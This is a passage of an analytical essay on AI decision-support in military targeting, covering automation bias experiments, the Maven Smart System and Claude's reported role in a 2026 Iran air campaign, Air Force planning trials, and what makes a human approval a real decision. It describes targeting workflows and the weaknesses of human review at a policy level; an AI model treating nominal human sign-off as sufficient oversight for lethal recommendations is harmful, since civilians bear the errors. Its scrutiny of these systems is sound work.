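A careless colleague could produce the same percentages by looking at nothing and following the model except for one time in 20, chosen at random. Of the five unsound recommendations in every hundred, the careful officer approves none, while the careless one approves 4.75 on average. The tracks explain the 90 points for the careful officer, who would have approved the same strikes without seeing the recommendations.

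To isolate the effect of the recommendation, researchers would have to show the same folder to comparable officers, some with the recommendation and some without. Even a shift of 90 points in such a trial could be reasonable, because an officer who knows that a source has been right 95 times in 100 should give it considerable weight, especially when the folder contains little other evidence. The sign of deference is approval that stays high when the recommendation is wrong and the folder contains evidence against it, which is why experiments on automation bias include planted errors.

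A small shift does not guarantee good judgment either. An officer who decides every folder by coin toss is not influenced by the model, but will reject about half of the sound strikes and approve about half of the unsound ones.

### Information about an attack and a verdict on it

Legal scholars who write about targeting distinguish tools that supply information for a proportionality judgment from tools that recommend a judgment. For the depot, an information tool might estimate that a strike at noon would kill eight civilians. A recommendation tool would also recommend whether to judge those deaths excessive in relation to delaying the armoured division by two days.

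The case against recommendation tools starts from the judgment that proportionality requires. Proportionality is a standard, not a rule like a speed limit that anyone can apply with a measuring device. Others will judge how the commander weighed harm against advantage by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Officers learn what counts as reasonable through training, experience and argument with one another. A machine-learning system instead fits the new case to patterns in old ones. It may miss what is particular to this depot, for example that some of the people around it have joined the fighting, or that the division filled its tanks last night and no longer needs the fuel.

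Some scholars also object on moral grounds. The judgment involves putting a value on human life, and they doubt that a machine that is neither alive nor mortal can understand what that means.

The objection about old patterns is weaker against current language models, which can read an account of the particular case and discuss it. Even if the moral objection holds, a model could predict quite accurately what experienced commanders would conclude. But predicting a judgment is different from making one, so if the commander adopts the prediction without further thought, nobody has weighed the eight deaths against the two days.

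Other scholars have suggested that programmers could build proportionality criteria into a weapon in advance, such as a cautious limit on expected civilian harm that a commander can adjust. Whoever set the limit would then be exercising human judgment, but about a class of attacks, without knowing about this depot or what stands next to it.

Information tools look safer, and the ICRC sees uses for them. They can help a force find out where civilians are and choose weapons that endanger fewer of them. In some countries, software already estimates civilian casualties, and commanders use the estimates as one source among others.

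Even so, a tool that only supplies information can help settle both whether to strike and who authorises the strike. Suppose 12 people live and work around the depot, and the software labels four of them as fighters because they are men who carry rifles. In a district where farmers carry rifles, the label may well be wrong, but it still lowers the estimate of civilian deaths from 12 to eight before the commander starts to weigh the strike. If local rules send every strike with ten or more expected civilian deaths to a higher headquarters, the label also changes who gives the approval.

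Militaries relied heavily on numbers in targeting before they used AI. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) traces these "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to present systems, and argues that relying too heavily on computer models could displace the qualitative judgment that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. When a tool presents an estimate as a single figure next to a fixed threshold, it comes very close to making a recommendation.

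Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the idea that decision-support tools merely augment human decisions. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that the tools increasingly have a role in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Their account of what happened is only as reliable as those reports, but their argument for examining these three activities does not depend on them. All three come before a strike is approved, so the argument could hold even if a human approved every strike.

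The line between giving information and making a recommendation does not mark where a tool begins to take part in a decision. The line is still useful for deciding what to ask a tool, and there are good reasons not to ask one for a verdict on proportionality.

### What differs when the adviser is a model

Headquarters staff already filter candidate targets and recommend a shorter list to the commander, who has never seen most of the ones they rejected. A model that cuts 10,000 detections to 50 does what a team of analysts would have done more slowly, and on this view the commander's position has not changed.

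The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe decision-making in cases such as the response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as a team effort, in which many experts use their own analysis and judgment to produce parts of the overall decision. That supports the comparison with staff work, but it also counts against the claim that whoever prepares the material merely advises. Staff officers take part in decisions, and the law treats them as participants. Greipl's Lieber Institute essay cites the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of armed conflict. If a model does a planner's work, that is a reason to conclude that it takes part too, although it cannot bear a planner's duties.

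AI advisers should be compared with real staff officers, who get tired, have prejudices and may keep quiet when a general has made up his mind. Greipl thinks that lawyers tend to imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker in full control of the technology, and that this picture is wrong about both people and machines. A model may be the better adviser in some respects. It can go through every report at any hour, and an officer can ask it for the best argument against its own recommendation without embarrassing a colleague.

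It is harder to find out why a model gave its answer than why an officer did. A commander can ask a major why she ranked the depot above the bridge, and may learn that she spoke to the pilot who flew over it. The major could be mistaken or lying, but she remembers what she did, and the commander can call the pilot. A language model will also explain its ranking on request, but the explanation may be a sensible argument for the ranking without accurately describing how the model arrived at it. Checking that argument against the reports is worthwhile, but if the reports don't cover the point, the commander has no one like the pilot to call.

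The National Academies point out that human experts in a team challenge one another. This works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose three analysts check a site and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a bus garage for a depot. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If they all run the same images through one model with the same error rate, they may get the same wrong answer, and the chance that all three are wrong could stay near one in ten. Real analysts are not fully independent, because they attend the same schools and read the same reports, and a force could use several different models. But a headquarters that replaces many analysts with one remote model may lose disagreements that used to expose errors, and may mistake three matching answers for confirmation. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can cascade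 when several systems feed into the same decision.

A faster pace also leaves a commander less time to question each nomination. A commander who receives five a day from an analyst can question each for half an hour. If a model supplies 200, the same two and a half hours leave 45 seconds for each. The commander doesn't have to act on all 200, and the ICRC suggests slowing the process at certain points to leave time for deliberation. But slowing down gives up some of the speed that forces buy these tools for, so a commander under pressure has a reason to skip it.

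Trust in a model also develops differently from trust in an analyst. Over several months, a commander learns which analyst exaggerates and which one is reliable about fuel but weak on bridges. A force can get to know a model faster because, unlike a new officer, it can be tested on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it. The results apply only to the version tested and to conditions that resemble the test, so the ICRC recommends testing a system again whenever a modification alters its function or effects. An officer who has spent six months learning when to doubt a model's answers may not know that a supplier's update has changed it.

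## What remote tools now do in planning and targeting

The US military's main software for finding and managing targets is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in one region or for one kind of task) now uses the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets.

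Officials have demonstrated the software in public, but Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the software produced in the war with Iran. Most accounts of its wartime use therefore come from journalists' unnamed sources, and these accounts differ on how much the AI contributed.

### From a detection to a strike order

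*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The system first gathers data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellites and drones. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each potential target. People remain responsible for checking the labels.

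Analysts cannot check what the models leave unmarked. One satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. The boxes the models draw therefore filter what analysts look at.

When a user selects a boxed object, an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the software can draft courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions.

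In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a detection moves into what he called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said staff used to carry detections by hand between eight or nine systems. He described the new process as identifying a target, coming up with a course of action and "actioning" the target. He did not mention the steps that American doctrine puts in between, such as validating the target and estimating civilian harm, so it is unclear from his description where in the software they happen.

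Language models such as Claude work with the detections that vision models produce. According to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, they can find patterns across time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. For example, if vision models had marked tanker lorries at a dozen places over a month, a language model might find from those records that the lorries return to one warehouse every third night, which could be the first sign of a fuel depot.

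### What Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post gives the most specific account of Claude's part in it. Two people told the paper that during the planning Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stock levels and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

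Other sources described a smaller role. One who knew Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that targeting remained "human-driven". Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people who said that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

These accounts may describe the same work. An analyst might ask Claude to summarise which sites appear most often in a month of reports, then add those sites to a target list. One witness could call that summarising intelligence and another suggesting targets. The Post's sentence also covers Maven and Claude together, so the coordinates may have come from the vision models or from an ordinary database.

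Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His statement is consistent with these reports, because none claims that software approved a strike. Whether Claude took part in choosing targets depends on whether people weighed each suggestion against other evidence. Neither the Pentagon nor the newspapers' sources have described that step in detail.

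The Guardian's claim about legal grounds would matter most if it is right, because the software would then be giving a verdict as well as information. Little evidence supports the claim so far. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed mention a policy library that runs on a language model, but it is meant to help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

Claude may not have been the only language model involved. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* attributes a role in the campaign to Grok, from Musk's company xAI, based on a statement by the Pentagon's AI chief. The article's claim that the administration used Grok "to direct" thousands of missile strikes is much larger than the headline's claim that Grok helped. In March, CBS News had reported that Claude was the only large AI model operating on the Pentagon's classified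 systems.

### Checking the figures

Most discussions of the campaign include three figures that measure different things: 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, 13,000 in 38 days, and a capacity of 5,000 in a day.

The first is a count of targets that US forces struck. CSIS puts it at more than 1,000, and it also appears in the Post's report, reprinted in The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the same report for a different claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time. The Post's two sources spoke of hundreds of suggested targets during planning. There is no public count of how many of these were among the thousand that forces struck.

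The comparisons with earlier wars do not agree either. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but according to Kane and Chaudhry the pace was a little more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If forces without Maven reached nearly half the pace in 2003, the tenfold figure cannot be measured against their previous best. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and bases a force has, so the software can account for only part of any increase.

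The White House published the second number, more than 13,000 targets, on 8 April. The total included over 2,000 targets for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry. Stanley gave the same total and also spoke of targets, but the headline on his remarks called them strikes, as did Kane and Chaudhry. The difference matters because a single target, such as a large depot, may need three strikes. Stanley said that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct these missions, which does not mean that Maven found or nominated all 13,000 targets.

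The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, with 13,000 over 38 days, or about a third of the first day's total. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led Central Command until 2025, said his staff had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The campaign's average was well below that capacity, perhaps because the most obvious targets were gone after the first days or because crews and munitions limited the pace.

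The figure of 5,000 targets in a day has the weakest basis. Kane and Chaudhry cite Manson's book for the claim that the programme has accelerated targeting to that level. CSIS cites the same book for an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Five times 1,000 is 5,000, so the figure may be a projection from that estimate. The campaign totals provide no evidence that US forces struck 5,000 targets in a single day.

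Tech Brew reported that identifying targets took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently about 20 people in the Iran campaign. The comparison originally came from an assessment of the 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which about 20 soldiers from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell. The result is impressive, but the exercises had no enemy shooting back or hiding among civilians, and they don't show how many people identified targets in the war with Iran.

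During the campaign, month-to-month use of Maven rose by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones, according to the Pentagon. Peak daily use in tokens, the pieces of text that its language models read and write, rose about 45-fold and at one point reached roughly 20 billion. Extrapolating from a growth rate that Palantir claims, CSIS estimates that Maven has 80,000 users. At that peak, each user would account on average for 250,000 tokens a day, or very roughly 190,000 words, which would take more than 12 hours to read. Users must therefore have left much of that text unread.

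### Outside the United States

NATO allies use Maven too, according to CSIS. Israel has its own systems, including one used in Gaza that could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before, according to a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces cited by Tech Brew. If the system worked every day, that would be a 730-fold increase. Like the Post's "hundreds", the figure counts nominations and does not show how many were sound or led to a strike. It is better evidence of how the analysts' work changed, from producing about one target a week to judging around 100 a day.

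War on the Rocks reports that Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among officers. Officers who need such help may be less able than others to notice when the tools are wrong.

### Agents and office tools

Maven's users mostly start from a question or an object on the screen. The Pentagon also wants software that can search without either. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) lists seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, and a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

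Taken literally, that scope covers everything from a commander's first aims to the strike. The wording doesn't specify whether agents would carry out any of the steps or only support the people who do. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Department of War's press release for the June launch, describes a supporting role. It states that agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds", and that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The agents would still help frame decisions, because they determine which developments reach a commander and when. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners.

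It is hard to tell how much of this works. The strategy called for initial demonstrations within six months, but in August Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The June launch shows that the project has partners and money, but not that a commander has used its options in an operation.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former software executive, who argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and so must fail at tasks that need more. His argument shows that such tasks exist, but not that sorting intelligence reports is one of them. The article also cites a defence official outside the programme, who said that offices building their own agents are very enthusiastic, but that tracking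 every agent's performance is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible.

ChatGPT Mil is further from the fighting. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February the plan to add it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for about three million staff, and the Pentagon did so in August. According to the Department of War, the tool supports "document-heavy" unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official suggested that logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply records or draft transport requests.

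Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials at both OpenAI and the Pentagon do not want the portal's models used in combat. OpenAI again argued that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and computing power. Classification is probably the stronger barrier for now. The Pentagon has cleared ChatGPT Mil for Impact Level 5, below the level for Secret information, and a folder on a real target would normally be classified. However, under the January strategy, AI models would be available on GenAI.mil "at all classification levels", so this limit could change.

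Unclassified planning can still affect a campaign. If a model's summary of supply records understates the fuel available for a landing at the port, planners may drop the landing and bomb the depots instead. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that AI tools become normal as they spread through both office software and mission systems, which risks letting speed displace human consideration.

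The table places each function on a scale from informing decisions to acting alone. These placements are inferences from the descriptions above, because no official has classified the tools this way.

| Function | Rung | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maven marks objects in images | Filter, given the volume | Official demonstrations |
| Maven proposes forces for a strike | Rank | Official demonstrations |
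| Maven with Claude lists targets by importance | Rank | Two unnamed sources |
| Maven suggests weapons and evaluates legal grounds | Recommend | One newspaper's report |
| Agent Network presents options | Rank or recommend | Press release |
| ChatGPT Mil summarises and drafts | Filter, or recommend if a user asks for advice | Press release |

No public evidence puts any of them on the top two rungs, where a tool acts unless somebody stops it or acts alone.

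### The Las Vegas planning experiment

The most cited comparison of machine and human planners comes from a series of US Air Force trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. A unit of Nellis Air Force Base ran the third trial in September 2025 at an unclassified site in nearby downtown Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, describes how American, Canadian and British personnel tried out tools from seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the unit itself.

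Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes a test in which AI tools and people produced courses of action for a simulated battle. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

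The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. The human score would have been higher if it had reported only the best of seven human teams. In its account, the Air Force gives no viability figure for the other tools and does not say how many plans were scored.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further reasons for caution. The company with the winning tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative text so that its software could process the briefing. The recorded minute does not include that work, and in a war somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. The human planners had about 20 pages to read and an hour for the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. One was a junior airman with two years' training, and most had trained for air operations, although the problems also involved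 sea, space and electronic warfare.

This explains the gap but does not remove it. Headquarters in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software that stores every missile's range has an advantage there because, as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." But the experiment is better evidence that people struggle with 20 pages of new data in an hour than that software plans better than an experienced staff working on familiar problems.

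The trial covered one of the programme's 13 steps for making an executable plan. It used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and organisers added weather effects by hand. War on the Rocks describes the trial as a two-week sprint. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force has not named the companies and does not say in its account whether the tools ran in a data centre, so the result cannot be credited to remote language models specifically.

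The software had done less well in the second trial of the series. It produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while human staff needed about 16 minutes for three, but a general in the programme told reporters that not all the machine plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Developers had had only two weeks to build the tools.

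The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* nevertheless reports that the software was about as accurate as humans in that trial. Both statements can be true, because human planners also make mistakes. The article also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and no officer could examine all 300 in the time available. The extra plans are useful only if someone, or another program, can find the faulty ones.

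In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a later trial in which organisers measured the crew with and without the companies' tools. This design isolates the tools' effect better than a contest between people and machines. The Air Force reported faster work and less mental load, but gave no viability figures. The Army is testing its own planning tool, COA-GPT. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the tool could cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

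### What viability leaves out

A viable plan is one that could work given limits such as the fuel and forces available. Suppose one plan is to bomb the fuel depot at noon, which would kill eight civilians and delay the armoured division by two days. Another is to block the road at night, which would kill nobody and delay the division by three days. Both are viable, so a tool that always proposed the first would score as well on viability as one that always proposed the second. The score also does not show whether delaying the division was the right aim, or what the enemy would do next.

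Judging that kind of quality requires experts who can say what good staff work looks like. *MA-Bench* (October 2026) tests 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff turns higher orders and a large amount of information into a defined problem before it develops courses of action. Each model receives a packet of planning documents and writes a brief, which a judge grades against criteria that experts supplied. The method counts critical and harmful errors separately from the overall score, which is useful because a brief that gets 19 of 20 points right but misses the hospital beside the depot should not pass.

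*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decision-making and reports "severe and systemic capability gaps". Closed models consistently did better than open ones, and the models made much worse tactical decisions under the constraints of real deployment. Suppliers have released stronger models since the study in March, so its ranking is probably out of date. Its finding about deployment conditions may hold for longer, because a force in the field will still have poor connections and incomplete data.

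Factual reliability varies with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite 2025 results from a benchmark called HalluLens, on which models working from memory gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. In Las Vegas the tools worked from a fixed set of documents that people had checked, which is a common way to reduce invented answers, and Ohlund's team observed none. An officer who gives a model the 20 relevant reports on the depot can expect much more accurate answers than one who has it answer from memory.

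*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examined how models behave when they make strategic choices themselves in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with each model taking part in 14. Games about shifting alliances or a transition of power between states could last up to 40 turns. Games about a contest over resources, a possible first strike, a standoff or the survival of a regime had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

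The study describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated, but its design limits what the games can show about any one model. Gemini played ten of its 14 games against a deadline and Claude only six, so time pressure could explain a difference between the two. The games also put the models in charge of states, which is the top rung of the ladder, while the tools in Maven and Agent Network advise people who can refuse. A model's behavior when it plays a president may therefore not predict whether it would give a cautious colonel a good summary.

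Any of these results may also soon be out of date. The January strategy directs officials to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The third Las Vegas trial took place in September 2025, and its results came out the following January. Under the new rule, the model used in such a trial could be replaced three or four times before the results are published.

Growth in use cannot replace such tests. The Pentagon has claimed a 1,775 per cent increase in its use of AI, but *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that fewer than half of Pentagon employees use the technology and that the quality of the resulting work is still in question. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It offers considerable evidence of speed, but for quality it relies mainly on the fact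 that people review the labels.

The Iran campaign has not provided the missing measure. The White House described all 13,000 targets as legitimate, while journalists documented damage to civilian buildings. Investigators have not yet established whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab. The number of targets also does not show whether hitting them advanced the war's aims. Defense One reported in September that the fighting had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations based on a 90-day outlook.

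## When a human approval counts as a human decision

Pete Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions holds only if a person who approves something has also judged it. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because a reviewer may lack the time, information or ability to challenge what the software proposes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

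A human approval counts as a human decision if the approver could have found a reason to refuse and acted on it. The approver needs time to examine the target, information that does not depend on the tool's conclusion, the competence to judge that information, and the authority to refuse without penalty. An officer who lacks any of these can still click "approve", and the record of that click looks the same as the record of a real decision.

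### What an approver needs

Suppose the folder on the fuel depot contains 20 reports and a dozen photographs, and takes half an hour to read properly. An officer with one minute can read only the summary. She might reject an absurd target, such as one in the middle of a lake, but she will not see the photograph of children's bicycles against the fence.

More time would not help an officer whose screen shows only a location and a score of 94 per cent. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that people who approve machine-made target profiles contribute only "nominal input". The software selects the features it treats as relevant, combines them and presents a person or building as ready to attack, without the context needed to interpret the data. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses his legal protection only while he takes part, and a profile drawn from last month's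 phone signals does not show whether he is taking part today.

Villar accepts tools that only present what sensors and people have gathered, because users can make their own assessment. Her criticism is also less persuasive when a tool lets users open the original reports and they do so. Information can be independent of the model's conclusion even if software found it. A photograph of the depot, for example, shows tanker lorries whatever the model concluded, but a confidence score only restates the conclusion.

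Competence includes knowing both the subject and how the tool goes wrong. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that control can become harder as AI improves. Operators who only watch displays may stop paying attention, and their skills may decay until they are too difficult to regain. A headquarters that meets this condition when it adopts a tool could therefore fail it a few years later. Users also cannot learn about a weakness that nobody has measured. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

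An officer can have formal authority to refuse but little practical freedom to do so. If an approval takes one click and a refusal requires a written explanation to a colonel, a tired officer has a reason to approve. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system falsely reported an American missile launch. Petrov later said the army reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log during the emergency.

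The conditions can also fail when each person in a chain assumes somebody else has checked. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts a case that CNN uncovered. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

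The case is only partly evidence against human review, because a human did catch the error, though only after it had passed the analyst and whoever set the operation in motion. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a chatbot was probably the wrong tool for this work, in an article The Western Journal ran as *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. That advice is useful to the analyst, but people further along the chain can use it only if the report discloses that a chatbot supplied the finding, because a standard format makes a chatbot's guess look like any other piece of intelligence.

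### Minutes per target

A force can estimate in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

Ten hypothetical reviewers working 12 hours would have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and 1.4 minutes per target for 5,000. The target numbers match the first-day total in Iran and the claimed daily capacity that Kane and Chaudhry cite, but the calculation illustrates capacity and does not describe an actual operation.

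| Targets | Minutes for each | Minutes per reviewer if two people must check each target | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 209 |

The number of strikes in a day does not measure how long people spent reviewing the targets, because planners may have built the target folders over months. If the same ten people had worked on the 1,000 targets for 30 days, they would have had 216 minutes for each, even if every missile landed on the first morning. But an old review needs updating, because a family may have moved into the building since then. Reviewers also eat, attend briefings and hand over to the next shift. If that takes a quarter of their time, 7.2 minutes per target falls to 5.4.

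An average can also hide a sensible division of effort. Reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 900 easy targets, such as runways, and have 54 minutes for each of the 100 hard ones. This works well if people decide which targets are easy, but if the model sorts them, a house it has mistaken for a radar station gets only two minutes of review.

### What people do with wrong advice

An approver who meets all four conditions may still defer to the tool. Researchers test for this by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

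*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment using a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right. The researchers had reminded participants that errors could mean the deaths of children, and the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

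In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, the figure was 67.3 per cent. Participants almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed. In the second experiment, 65 per cent of their first answers were right, but after the robot disagreed, only 41.3 per cent of their final answers were right, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

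Random advice can do this much damage because it can lead people to change a correct answer when it disputes them. If 65 of 100 first answers are right and a robot disputes all 100, people who give way to it will usually give up a correct answer. Agreement had a less visible effect, on confidence. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed were about 16 per cent more confident in it, although random agreement is no evidence that an answer is right.

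The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of disputed answers when the adviser was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, which is closer to what a military analyst would see.

Trained targeting staff would probably resist better than the participants did. The participants had unlimited time, but they had no folder or specialist training and could examine only an image without its symbol. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when people lack independent information and competence, but much weaker evidence about an analyst who has both. Holbrook and colleagues recommend further tests with military, police and emergency medical personnel.

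In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave participants advice they could check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the features obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

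People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers follow the same pattern, those given a short introduction to AI could trust it more than those given none.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences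 such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public switched at about the same rate for both.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than deference. This figure is doubtful because the trials appear to include people who were right the first time and had nothing to change when the AI agreed. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and they describe the count as limited to cases in which the AI had contradicted the participant. But the study counts 1,592 trials, which is roughly the number expected to involve AI advice of any kind. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people doing five easier rounds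 each would produce about 1,560 such trials.

The gap between cadets and the public is more reliable, and cadets resemble targeting staff much more closely than online volunteers do. They were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. But fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that military training made the difference. The cadets also didn't face the fatigue of a long campaign or pressure from a general to find more targets. The experiment tested only whether people accept a wrong answer, not whether they notice what a tool has left out, such as the 60 fuel depots that the filter dropped in the earlier example.

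People may be more sceptical of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from 2025, compared robot and human advisers on ethical dilemmas in military decisions. Many participants doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following its advice blindly. The participants were reporting what they thought, and they might act differently under pressure. An officer who distrusts a machine's moral advice may still accept its casualty estimates.

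More accurate tools will not necessarily make people more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. At 7.2 minutes per target, a reviewer sees 100 targets in a 12-hour shift. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, one of those targets is wrong on average, and the reviewer may approve dozens of correct ones in a row before reaching it.

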